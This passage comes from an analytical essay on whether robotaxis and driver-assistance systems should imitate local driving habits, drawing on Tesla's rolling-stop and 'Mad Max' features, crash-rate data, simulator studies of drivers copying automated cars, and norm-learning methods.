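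| Tesla rolls through a four-way stop, 2020 to 2022 | Tesla wrote the feature and listed its conditions | Yes |

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's "rolling stop" is the clearest case of a company copying an illegal driving habit. Many American drivers slow down at a stop sign but don't stop if nobody is coming. In October 2020, Tesla added this behavior to Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance system, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises.

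NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for the feature. The owner had to switch it on. The car had to be approaching a junction where every road has a stop sign, at less than 5.6 mph, with good visibility and no road with a limit above 30 mph. It also had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

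Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, and the day after the second meeting it decided to disable the feature in all 53,822 cars that had it. The company knew of no crash or injury that the feature had caused. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

Musk had a reasonable argument. At 5.6 mph a car travels 2.5 metres a second, and with a half-second reaction time and firm braking, it can stop in under 2 metres. The seven conditions were also stricter than those most human drivers set themselves.

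But two of the conditions relied on the car detecting everyone nearby, and a full stop is useful mainly when a driver has missed someone. Stopping gives the driver another second or two to notice a child behind a parked van. A car that stops only after detecting somebody loses that extra time when it has missed someone. The risk at any one junction is tiny, but a company's cars repeat it at every quiet junction they cross.

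People who roll through stop signs may not want a self-driving car to do the same. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she does it when it's safe, and would rather not be stuck behind a Waymo that stops on an empty street. But she didn't entirely trust the car to judge the risk. Her view makes sense if rolling through is acceptable only for drivers with good judgement, because she trusts her own judgement but not yet fully the car's.

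A year after that recall, Tesla issued another for 362,758 cars because FSD could act unsafely around junctions. The examples in Fortune (2023) again include failing to come to a complete stop. The software also didn't always follow speed limits.

### Profiles that the driver chooses

In October 2025, Tesla brought back a driving profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its other profiles. According to Electrek, the name dates from 2018, when Musk described an earlier version as suited to harder traffic and mentioned Los Angeles. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) quotes the release notes: "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." Within a day, people had posted videos of cars going more than 15 mph over the limit and rolling through stop signs. One owner reported going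 65 mph in a 35 mph zone.

The driver picks Tesla's Mad Max profile and can use it anywhere, so the mode does not adapt to local driving, despite the appeal to Los Angeles. The car would be just as fast in a quiet town where nobody drives that way. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* makes a better case for pushiness, based on the experience of learning to drive in Boston. In heavy traffic there, a driver who is not a little pushy gets cut off repeatedly. Boston drivers have a bad name partly because some stay pushy when the road is clear. By this reasoning, a car should be pushy only in dense traffic, whatever the city or the owner's preference.

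NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max and, as EVMagz reports, repeated that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying the law. Holding the driver responsible makes legal sense when a person supervises the system, but it doesn't explain why a company should offer a setting that exceeds the speed limit.

The regulator had opened a wider inquiry earlier that month, covering 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the inquiry began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes. Some cars had run red lights, and others had driven against the direction of traffic while changing lanes. EVMagz later put the count at about 80, from 62 driver complaints, 14 Tesla reports and four media accounts, and said Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to respond. Most of these violations look like errors, since no local habit calls for driving on the wrong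 side of the road, and the agency is asking whether the software can detect signals, signs and lane markings and respond properly.

Tesla now also runs robotaxis, for which it can't hold a supervising owner responsible. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in active school zones. Lambert (2026) points out in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the evidence is thin so far: three videos from social media, four incidents by the agency's count, and no crashes. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate the fleet, which it estimates at roughly 1,000 vehicles.

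### Is it safer to speed with everyone else?

Speeding is the best test of whether vehicles should drive as the locals do, because it is so common and people defend it as safer. A car that keeps to a 55 mph limit while everyone else does 65 forces other drivers to brake or overtake, and each overtaking risks a collision. If the next lane has 20 cars per mile, 200 of them will pass the slow car every hour, whereas none would pass it if it also drove at 65.

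In *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application to sell FSD in Europe, Tesla asks regulators for an exemption that would let the system exceed the speed limit it detects in order to suit the surrounding traffic. The supporting study took 708 random samples from European roads in which the system was already exceeding the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases it was going no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic, and in 99.9% it was going no faster than the fastest vehicle nearby. These figures show that the car conforms to other drivers, but not that conforming is safe, because the study did not compare these cars with others that kept to the limit on the same roads.

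One argument against speeding is that a small difference in speed can determine whether a car stops just short of a pedestrian or hits one hard. A car travelling at 30 mph stops in about 26 metres if its driver takes a second to react and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second. With the same reaction time and braking, a car that started at 35 mph would still be doing about 22 mph after 26 metres, and one that started at 40 mph would be doing about 32 mph.

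An automated vehicle may react faster than a person. With a reaction time of half a second, it could stop in under 20 metres at 30 mph. At 35 mph it would need about 25 metres, slightly less than the human driver needs at 30. Speeding could be defended on that basis, but the extra 5 mph would give up nearly all of the vehicle's advantage in stopping distance to save time. Pedestrians also judge a gap by the speed of the approaching car, and can't see how fast its software reacts.

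The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson's power model relates the number of crashes on a road to its average speed. If the average speed changes by some ratio, the number of injury crashes changes by roughly the square of that ratio, the number of serious and fatal crashes by the cube, and the number of fatal crashes by the fourth power. If the average rises by 10%, say from 30 to 33 mph, the model predicts 21% more injury crashes, 33% more serious and fatal ones, and 46% more fatal ones. Later research also found that crashes increase with speed, though with smaller exponents for towns than for country roads.

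The power model describes average speeds, so it doesn't directly show whether one car should match the others. Defenders of matching usually cite a 1964 study by David Solomon, which compared the speeds of crashed vehicles on American rural highways with the speeds of ordinary traffic there. The results formed a U-shaped curve, in which drivers near the average speed crashed least, and slower and faster drivers crashed more.

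The slow side of the curve is much weaker evidence than it looks. Many slow vehicles in the crash records were slowing down to turn, or had just turned onto the road. Turning is dangerous in itself, and when later researchers excluded turning vehicles, most of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared. Solomon also had to rely on estimates of how fast vehicles were going before they crashed. In the 1990s, researchers in Adelaide, Australia, reconstructed the speeds of crashed cars and compared them with the speeds of cars measured at the same places and times of day. They found that risk rose steeply above the speed limit, and found no extra risk below it.

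Another argument for matching other drivers' speed came from the economist Charles Lave, who found in the 1980s that American states with more varied speeds had more road deaths, while average speed seemed to matter little. But roads with more varied speeds can have more deaths even if driving slowly protects the slow driver. Suppose, for illustration, that each driver's risk of a fatal crash rises with the fourth power of their own speed. Two cars at 50 and 70 mph then have about 17% more combined risk than two cars at 60. The fast car accounts for all of the increase, while the slow car has less than half the risk of a car at 60, so its driver would be no safer speeding up.

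The commonsense worry about a car that crawls along a fast motorway may still be justified. The difference in speed there can be large, and there are no pedestrians for a faster car to hit. Moving with the traffic may well be safer in some such cases, though a car can often reduce the difference legally by keeping to the slow lane. On a city street, the difference is usually smaller and people on foot bear much of the added risk. Most people who speed there also don't call it acceptable in surveys. So the safety argument for matching traffic speed is weakest on streets with people walking and cycling, and Tesla's proposed exemption would be easier to defend if it applied only to motorways.

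### When a machine sounds its horn

A horn can prevent a collision if the other driver hasn't noticed the car and has time to react. The usual example is a driver reversing out of a parking space towards a car that can't get out of the way. The expected benefit of honking is the chance that it prevents a bump, multiplied by the harm the bump would do. This has to be weighed against the total annoyance, which is the annoyance to each person in earshot multiplied by the number of people. A considerate company would have its cars honk only when the expected benefit is greater than the total annoyance, so they would honk far less at night in a residential street than at noon beside a motorway.

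In the summer of 2024, Waymo's cars woke residents of flats near a San Francisco car park night after night. Cars returning there in the small hours honked at each other as they manoeuvred in and out of spaces. Waymo explained that it had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle backed up too close, to avoid low-speed collisions, and it changed the software to quieten the car park.

The honking feature made sense on a street, where a reversing car would usually have a human driver who could hear the horn and brake. In the car park, both cars belonged to Waymo, which could have coordinated them silently, so the honking disturbed the neighbours for little benefit. The cars were following a human habit where no human driver needed the warning, and no rule about San Francisco's horn customs would have prevented that.

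Local honking customs matter more when human drivers can hear the car. In a city where drivers routinely honk to announce themselves, someone may pull out in front of a car that stays silent, while a tap on the horn could startle people in a city where drivers rarely honk. A company might reasonably adapt how readily its cars honk as a warning, but it has no reason to copy angry honking, which only expresses an anger the car doesn't have.

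People also honk at driverless cars. Plocek was sitting outside a Los Angeles restaurant when a Waymo stopped and blocked the road, and somebody honked at it. Another diner called out that there was no driver to hear. Plocek sides with the person honking, arguing that the cars can register the sound and that the company ought to learn when they annoy people. Plocek assumes that the company receives and uses this signal, but doesn't show that it does.

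Honking might help an operator find where its self-driving cars fail to meet local expectations. The operator could compare how often people honk at its cars with how often they honk at human drivers on the same streets, which would allow for local honking habits. A junction where people honk at the robotaxis five times as often would be a good place to look for such a failure.

### What the crash rates leave out

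The study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) can't show whether Waymo's assertive style made the roads safer, because its data end in 2024, before the style changed. If crash figures did show this, the style would be easy to defend. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes. The cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

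Waymo's own data through June 2026, which include the assertive period, show 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, regardless of who was at fault. The rates below, also from Waymo, are injury crashes per million miles.

| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
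| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |

The reduction is largest in San Francisco, where people first noticed the assertive style, but this is weak evidence that the style helped, because the rates also include the cautious years. Waymo's own rate is fairly similar everywhere, while the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so most of the variation in the last column comes from differences in the human rate.

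In the IIHS study, by contrast, San Francisco had the smallest clear reduction. Unlike that study, Waymo counts only injuries in its table, raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes, and adjusts that rate for the streets where its cars drive most. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's low figure may only reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes people would report.

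Even a perfectly measured fleet-wide crash rate would combine the effect of assertiveness with the effects of other differences between the cars and human drivers, such as the fact that the cars don't drink, get tired or look at a phone. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, a cautious robotaxi has 0.60 and an assertive one has 0.75 (again, invented numbers). The company could truthfully announce 85% fewer crashes than human drivers before the change and 81% fewer after it. Hardly anyone would notice the difference, but assertiveness would have raised the fleet's crash rate by a quarter.

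The figures could also leave out the crashes that assertive driving is most likely to cause. Waymo's comparison includes a crash only if its car touched something. If a Waymo pushed into a gap and the driver behind swerved into a third car, the crash would not count. The human figures leave out such crashes too, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it can't show whether the new style causes more of them. The human figures also exclude freeways, where merging is fastest.

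Nobody can yet properly compare one company's driving style with another's, because Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Tesla reports that cars using supervised FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions on ordinary roads than manually driven Teslas with safety features on. But owners decide when to switch FSD on, and Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic density, weather or time of day. It describes the results as associations, not evidence of cause.

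Tesla's European road tests have a similar limitation. The company tested FSD on set routes in six cities that it describes as having distinct traffic cultures, without training the system on those routes. The system failed only 2 of 829 tests at motorway entries, compared with 191 of 2,707 at stop signs. A test counted as a failure only when the safety driver intervened, so a merge that angered the driver behind and made them brake would have passed.

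To measure the effect of assertive driving, an operator would have to run gentle and brisk styles at the same time. It could assign cars at random to one or the other, on the same streets at the same hours, with otherwise identical software. Comparing crash rates alone would take too long. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.60 and 0.75 crashes per million miles at the 5% significance level, each group would need to drive about 470 million miles, far more than Waymo's whole fleet had driven by June 2026.

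The operator would therefore also have to count more frequent events, such as hard braking by the driver behind, pedestrians stepping back, honks and minutes of delay. If hard braking were a hundred times as common as injury crashes and its rate differed between the groups by the same proportion, about 5 million miles per group would be enough. Hard braking is less certain evidence of harm than an injury, but it reflects some of the effect on other people when a car pushes in.

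To test local adaptation, an operator would need to try both driving settings in a city where drivers push in and in one where they wait. If the brisk setting did better in both cities, the operator could use it in both, but would have no evidence that its cars should drive differently in each.

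## Does a fleet change the habits of the people around it?

A trial comparing brisk and gentle robotaxis would measure how other drivers react to each style, but it could miss a slower change in how those drivers behave when no robotaxi is near. If people copy the machines around them, a fleet may entrench a bad local habit by adopting it or help to end it by refusing to.

Suppose 60% of human drivers in a city roll through stop signs, and robotaxis come to make up a tenth of the traffic (the numbers are invented). Someone watching a junction would see 64% of cars roll through if every robotaxi did the same, and 54% if every robotaxi stopped. That ten-point difference could matter, because in the studies that Harith and Mahmud reviewed, how people drove was more closely linked to what they thought others did than to what they thought others approved of.

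A company might try to stay neutral by having its cars roll through stop signs 60% of the time. But if a police campaign then cut rolling stops among human drivers to 40%, a fleet still set to 60% would keep the overall rate at 42%.

Streetsblog California's opinion piece *Waymo may finally teach Americans the speed limit* (2025) argues that a fleet could improve drivers' habits. Cyclists and pedestrians are so used to drivers going 5 or 10 mph over the limit that a car keeping to it stands out. The argument depends on drivers who notice the difference slowing down themselves.

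### Driving beside a convoy

The best evidence that drivers copy automated vehicles comes from simulators, and most of it concerns following distance. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014) asked 30 people to follow a car along a simulated motorway. In two of the three conditions, they drove near platoons, lines of vehicles that software holds at a fixed spacing. The vehicles were 0.3 seconds apart in one kind of platoon and 1.4 seconds apart in the other, or about 9 and 44 metres at 70 mph.

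People driving beside the tightly spaced platoons followed the car in front more closely and spent more time less than a second behind it, a gap the researchers treat as unsafe. The effect did not carry over from one platoon condition to the other, so it may fade once the platoon is gone.

People who have themselves travelled in an automated convoy may keep the habit longer. Skottke and Huestegge (2014) studied these drivers after they took back control and recommended considering countermeasures against following too closely.

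An earlier experiment suggests that this copying has a limit. Gouy, Diels and colleagues (2013), in *Do drivers reduce their headway to a lead vehicle*, measured the shortest gap that each of 42 drivers felt safe with. When the drivers travelled beside a platoon with 0.3-second gaps, their own gaps came very close to that minimum but did not go below it.

As part of LEVITATE, a European project to forecast the impact of automated driving, the Dutch road safety institute SWOV tested whether the effect grows with the share of automated vehicles. In the study, *Social contagion when driving among automated vehicles* (De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij, 2022), participants drove the same simulated route three times, with 0%, 50% or 100% of the surrounding vehicles automated. The automated cars followed 0.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead and moved off 0.1 seconds after a light turned green. The simulated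 human drivers followed 1.1 seconds behind and took 1.6 seconds to move off.

As the share of automated cars rose, participants followed more closely and drove faster on average, though still below the limit. They also set off sooner at a green light when the cars beside them were automated. The journal version, *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (2023), adds that their speed varied less. Participants drove in a simulator, where a crash could not hurt them, and 15 of the 32 people recruited felt too sick to finish, so the results come from about 17 drivers.

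A gap that is safe for a machine may be dangerous for a person who copies it. At 50 km/h, a half-second gap is about 7 metres. If the car in front brakes hard, a car whose software reacts in 0.1 seconds travels 1.4 metres before it brakes. A person who takes a full second to react travels 14 metres, and will hit the car in front if both brake equally hard. A fleet that drives faultlessly can therefore still spread a dangerous habit that was never local.

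De Zwart and colleagues point out that most forecasts of mixed traffic assume that adding automated cars to a road doesn't change how everyone else drives.

### Recognised and unrecognised cars

Whether people copy an automated car seems to depend on whether they can tell it is automated. Reddy's doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (2025), combined a field test, driving simulators and traffic models. In one simulator experiment, people turned from a side road into traffic that included automated cars. The table shows which gaps they accepted when those cars drove more or less defensively.

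| | Automated cars drive more defensively | Automated cars drive less defensively |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers can't tell they are automated | Larger gaps | Smaller gaps |
| Drivers can tell | Smaller gaps | Larger gaps |

Drivers imitated cars they took for ordinary traffic. When they recognised the cars as automated, they instead pulled out more boldly in front of cautious ones and held back from assertive ones. In the field test, people also cut in closer after overtaking a recognisable automated car than after overtaking a human-driven one. They cut in even closer after the researchers told them good things about the technology.

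Robotaxis are easy to recognise, so this weakens the arguments about both entrenchment and reform in their case. People may learn to take advantage of polite robotaxis, as the bridge game suggested, without becoming more polite to each other. Pushy robotaxis may make people more careful. People seem more likely to imitate privately owned self-driving cars that look like any other car.

People's reactions also change with practice, and Reddy lists long-term adaptation as a subject for further study. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to follow people over repeated encounters with an automated car. Each participant met the car 36 times, on a motorway, at a junction and at a roundabout. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and 45 chose online whether to yield or pass. The car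 made whatever move its software predicted would slow the person down, such as pulling in front.

The tactic worked at first, but by the end the online participants passed the car more often and the drivers at the wheel got further along the road. The online participants' behaviour didn't clearly change at the roundabout, because they rarely yielded there to begin with. The drivers at the wheel had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so they probably improved because they had learned what the car would do and how to avoid it, and not only because they became more skilled.

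### What has happened in cities?

Evidence from real streets is much thinner. The journalist John Lorinc reports anecdotes of robotaxis calming traffic, while InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a driver who goes ahead of them regardless of who has the right of way. These stories don't show how people drive when no robotaxi is around.

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo is not in the Vision Zero toolbox* (2026) objects that the data show no citywide safety benefit, but a benefit would be hard to detect yet. If robotaxis drove 2% of a city's miles and crashed 80% less often per mile than people, the city's total crashes would fall by 1.6%, which ordinary variation from year to year could easily hide. It would be hard to show that robotaxis have made people drive better for the same reason.

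Drivers' speeds would be better evidence. Waymo's *Advancing Vision Zero* (2025) analysed more than a million speed observations from ordinary streets in Phoenix and San Francisco. With similar data from before and after a robotaxi launch, and from a city without robotaxis, researchers could check whether human drivers slow down. They would have to separate drivers stuck behind a robotaxi from drivers with a clear road, because only the second group could show a change of habit.

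A few robotaxis can slow many drivers down without persuading them to drive more slowly by choice. If 2% of the cars on a single-lane street are robotaxis that keep to the speed limit, and nobody can overtake, a driver with 20 cars ahead has a 33% chance of being stuck behind at least one robotaxi. Drivers can speed up again as soon as the robotaxi ahead turns off.

### How many cars would it take?

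When people keep a habit mainly because others do, it can change suddenly. Suppose two drivers who meet each gain *a* if both follow the old habit, *b* if both follow a new one, and nothing if their habits differ. Once a share *p* of traffic has switched, a driver gains *pb* on average from the new habit and (1 − *p*)*a* from the old one, so switching is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). This tipping point is 50% if the habits are equally good, 33% if the new one is twice as good, and 20% if it is four times as good.

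Below the tipping point, people who try the new habit do worse and return to the old one. Robotaxis keep following the new one unless the company changes their software, so a large enough fleet could keep the habit going until others joined.

*Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules* (2009) analyzes a case in which people who meet must each step aside to the left or the right, and neither side is better. An even split between the two is unstable, and whichever side gains a majority takes over.

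Drivers differ in how many others they need to see with a new habit before they adopt it. Imagine 100 cars, of which 10 are robotaxis with a new habit. Fifteen drivers will adopt it once 10 cars have it, 20 more once 25 do, and the other 55 once 45 do, so eventually everyone adopts it. But if the group of 20 needs to see 30 cars instead of 25, the change stops at 25. Fleets of the same size could therefore change most drivers' habits in one city and few in another, and drivers' average attitudes might not be enough to predict which city would change.

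Other models give very different answers:

- In one version of the junction game in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017), collisions are so costly that a single car that always gives way does better than the rest, and the whole population ends up copying it.
- *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps* (2026) models a stretch of road where cars join and leave a motorway, with automated cars that give more or less weight to other people's delays. For each share of automated cars there is only one equilibrium, so traffic has no rival habit to tip into.

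The required share ranges from one car to half the traffic, depending on the payoffs the modeller assumes, and one model has no tipping point. None of these figures was measured in a city. The single-car result is also hard to reconcile with the bridge game, where real players took advantage of a car that always gave way.

Robotaxis are still far from most of these thresholds. Lorinc quotes an estimate that Waymo has about a tenth of San Francisco's ride-hailing market. If ride-hailing made up a tenth of the city's traffic (an invented figure), Waymo's share of traffic would be about 1%. Its share would be higher on some streets at some hours, so a habit specific to one busy junction might change before citywide ones do.

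The formula also suits merging better than speeding, because a merging driver benefits from doing what the other driver expects, while a driver in a hurry benefits from speeding whatever others do. To reduce speeding, a fleet would have to change what people think is normal or acceptable. This may be easier than it sounds, since few people in the ESRA survey approved of speeding, and some who speed may overestimate how many others approve.

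### Three robotaxis in a narrow street

Robotaxis from different companies now also have to deal with each other. In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin filmed a standoff between a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a Zoox. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) notes earlier "duels" between two robotaxis. Herger argues that developers trained these cars to cope with erratic people, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

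*无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the most detailed account of a standoff between a Cybercab, a Zoox and a Waymo. Parked cars lined both sides of the street, and the Waymo and the Zoox met head-on. The person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up to make room, moved forward and backed up again without clearing the way. The cars had no way to negotiate with those from other companies. Human drivers would probably have settled it with a glance or a wave.

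Copying local drivers wouldn't necessarily help, because driverless cars can't use a custom that relies on eye contact. Having each company keep its own standard everywhere wouldn't help either. Two cars that both wait three seconds and then go will block each other, and two that both back up won't get past each other either.

Any shared rule that gives the cars different roles would work, such as one that makes the car nearer a passing place reverse. In one of the games in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, simulated cars settled on giving way to the right in 49% of runs and to the left in 51%. Without a shared rule, two cars could each choose at random between going and reversing. They would pick compatible moves half the time, so the chance of still being stuck after five tries would be about 3%.

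The companies could also have their cars exchange radio messages, but a cyclist or human driver on the same street couldn't receive them. A visible rule would let people take part, and they might start using it among themselves.

A shared rule would not prevent every standoff. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, describes a November case that began when a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane. The remedy for that driving error is to fix the Waymo. Two filmed incidents are also weak evidence of how often robotaxis block each other.

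### Who asked the company to reform us?

Many people will object that nobody gave a taxi company the job of changing how a city drives. Its managers answer to investors, most of whom live elsewhere, while the people stuck behind its cars lose time. The company may also be wrong about which habits are bad. At the Belgian junction without signs, a fleet that always followed the written rule would disrupt a custom that many local drivers use to sort out who goes first.

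The usual reply is that copying a habit also influences people. A thousand cars that speed with the traffic make speeding look more normal and put pressure on slower drivers. Sagheb and colleagues say robots will inevitably influence the people they interact with. If so, the company can't avoid the charge of meddling by following local habits.

That reply is right, but it doesn't entitle the company to influence people however it likes. A driver who keeps to the speed limit also influences others, and nobody thinks they need permission. Deliberately trying to change how other people drive is different. Sagheb and colleagues developed software that predicts how people will adapt to a car over many encounters and uses those predictions to plan the car's moves. In a simulator study with 20 drivers, it maintained its influence better than earlier methods did. A company that used such software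 to change how a city's drivers behave would need a much better justification than one whose cars simply stopped at stop signs.

The objection is weakest where a legislature has already made the rule and most people say they support it. A robotaxi that keeps to a 30 mph limit is obeying a decision that the company didn't make. The objection is stronger for merging, because the law leaves much of how to merge up to drivers, and pushing in gently may be as good as waiting. A company that tried to teach a whole city to wait would be delaying people to impose its own taste.

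## How can a machine learn a local norm?

A company that wants its vehicles to fit in with a city, rather than drive as the company prefers, has to find out how people there drive. Norm learning means inferring rules of conduct from observed behaviour, instruction, text or correction. Most norm-learning work on driving uses recordings of traffic, which are plentiful and don't require researchers to question anyone.

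### What a driver's choices reveal

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a scoring rule and let software search for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for the scoring rule that would best explain it. For driving, it estimates how much weight a driver seems to put on speed, gaps and comfort.

Suppose a driver waiting to merge can take a gap that leaves 4 metres of room, or wait 5 seconds for one that leaves 10 (the numbers are invented). Suppose also that each metre of room adds *b* to an option's value for the driver and each second of waiting subtracts *a*. The small gap is then worth 4*b*, and waiting is worth 10*b* − 5*a*. If the driver takes the small gap, a second must matter more to them than 1.2 metres of room. If the same driver later refuses a 2-metre gap and waits 5 seconds for 10 metres, a second must matter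 less than 1.6 metres, so two choices are enough to place the driver's trade-off between those figures.

Real systems use more features and many more choices. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, scored a simulated car on avoiding other cars, holding its lane, staying on the road and using the controls gently. They collected examples of driving in a simulator and computed the feature weights that best explained those examples. Their car planned a short way ahead, chose the steering and acceleration with the highest total score, carried out the first step and planned again.

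The method can only explain behaviour using the features that engineers give it. If the driver in the example refused the 2-metre gap because a cyclist was in it, software that uses only times and distances would attribute the refusal to the driver's patience. The same mistake can happen with a whole city, when software attributes an effect of the city's roads to its drivers.

### One archetype, three countries

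Lu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to adapt a driving model from one country to another. They assume that drivers everywhere share most of what they know about driving, and that each culture adds a fairly small adjustment.

The shared part, called the driving archetype, is a neural network. It receives four successive snapshots of a car's speed, its acceleration and its time to collision with neighbours in eight directions. For each action the car could take, the network produces twelve numbers that summarise what is likely to follow, with later moments counting for less. The cultural part is a list of twelve weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the value of the action. With only two numbers, for example, an action that scored 3 and −2 would be worth 1 if both weights were 1, but −1 in a culture whose second weight was 2.

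The researchers first set all twelve weights to one and trained the network on German data. They then froze the network and adjusted only these twelve weights to fit Chinese driving. They did the same for the United States. Adjusting twelve numbers takes far less data than training a whole network, so they used only 1.33% of the Chinese data and 2.2% of the American data.

The three datasets record motorway driving in Germany (HighD), China (a set published by the drone maker DJI) and the United States (NGSIM). The main safety comparison used 100 randomly chosen cases from China and the United States. The table shows how far each model's times to collision typically were from the real drivers', measured by root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

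| Model | Error in China | Error in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| German model, recalibrated with a little local data | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| German model, used unchanged | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| Separate model trained on 80% of the local data | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |
| Separate model trained on 30% of the local data | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |

Recalibration cut the error by about two-thirds in China and more than nine-tenths in the United States. This suggests that a company entering Madrid or Toronto might need only a small set of local recordings.

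The comparison with the separate models is less informative because those models used a different kind of network. Their larger errors could come from that network, from the lack of earlier training on German data, or from both. To separate these causes, the researchers would have to train their own network from scratch on the same 1.33% of the Chinese data.

### Culture or congestion?

The German cars mostly travelled at 54 to 162 km/h, while the Chinese and American cars travelled at 0 to 90 km/h. The paper that Lu and colleagues cite for the Chinese data has "typical congestion scenarios" in its title. The differences they call cultural may therefore come partly from comparing open motorways with congested roads.

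Their analysis of driving styles supports the same conclusion. They ranked drivers by speed and acceleration, split them into equal thirds and called these conservative, moderate and aggressive. The "conservative" Chinese drivers averaged about 8 km/h (2.3 metres per second) and the American ones about 11 km/h. These drivers were almost certainly stuck in traffic, since hardly anybody drives that slowly on a motorway out of caution.

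The unchanged German model also came within 0.3 metres per second of the real average speed in China for all three groups, and recalibration improved this by at most 0.1. The network receives the car's recent speed and its position relative to its neighbours, so it can slow down in a jam without any cultural weights.

Time to collision improved much more, but the researchers' version of it is an odd measure of attitudes to safety. They divide the distance to a neighbour by the difference in speed, even when the cars are moving apart, so a car 20 metres ahead that is pulling away at 2 metres per second counts as 10 seconds from a collision. They also average over all the neighbours, so the figure depends heavily on how many cars are nearby and how similar their speeds are. It would change when a road filled up even if drivers' attitudes to risk stayed the same.

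Software could mistake a difference in road type for a cultural one if one city's recordings came from highways and another's from local roads. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (Huang, Zhang and Peng, 2018) used recordings from 98 cars with cameras to measure how closely people followed other vehicles in and around Michigan. The average time headway was 1.42 seconds on highways and 2.07 seconds on local roads.

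Lu and colleagues could check for this by recalibrating their German model on slow German traffic. If the twelve weights moved towards the Chinese ones, the weights would reflect congestion. If they stayed near the original German values, the case for culture would be much stronger.

Even if the weights capture culture, this study measures only how closely the model resembles local drivers. The training penalises any difference between the model's acceleration and the acceleration that a person chose in the same situation. A model that tailgates exactly like a local tailgater gets a perfect score. The test also can't show how people would respond to the model's driving, because the drivers in the recordings were responding to someone else. So a low error is not evidence that the car would be safe or that people would approve of it.

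### Copying the cars nearby

A car could also adapt by watching the cars around it, without any model of the city. Landolfi and Dragan proposed a "socially cohesive" car that does what nearby drivers do when they all do the same thing. They reasoned that drivers who act alike may know something the car has missed.

Their software compares the movements of cars in three groups: those that have passed through the spot where the car now is, those in its lane, and those nearby on the road. For each aspect of movement, such as speed or direction, it computes the group's average and its variance, which measures how much the cars differ. It penalises the car for departing from the average and divides the penalty by the variance. If three cars are travelling at 69, 70 and 71 mph, the variance is 1. At 55, 70 and 85 mph, the average is the same but the variance is 225, so the penalty for the same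 departure from 70 is 225 times smaller.

The researchers tried this in four simulated situations.

| Situation | What the other drivers do | Ordinary car | Copying car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stalled car that the sensors miss | Swerve around it | Crashes | Swerves |
| An approaching ambulance | Move to the right lane | Fails to give way | Moves right |
| Traffic slightly above the speed limit | Keep speeding | Keeps to the limit | Speeds up, but less than the others |
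| A lane that becomes an exit | Leave the motorway | Stays on its route | Takes the wrong exit |

The copying car only partly copies other drivers' speeding, because its original score still rewards keeping to the limit. It takes the wrong exit because it can't distinguish three drivers who happen to be going the same way from three drivers avoiding a danger.

People who watched videos of these situations mostly preferred the copying car. Landolfi and Dragan then ran a second study without the stalled car, so that neither car crashed. In that study, 83% still wanted to ride in the copying car and 91% wanted to share the road with it. The reported statistics imply that only 12 people took part, so the two percentages differ by one person.

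Copying nearby cars works best as a backup for poor sensors, because when every car ahead swerves, there is good reason to be careful. It is a worse way to learn norms, since what several drivers do can be a violation as easily as a courtesy. In Austin, four human drivers had passed the stopped school bus before the Waymo did. Copying would also become less reliable as fleets grew. Ten robotaxis with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, but an eleventh that copied them would count their behavior as ten separate pieces of evidence.

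### Reading the driver's handbook

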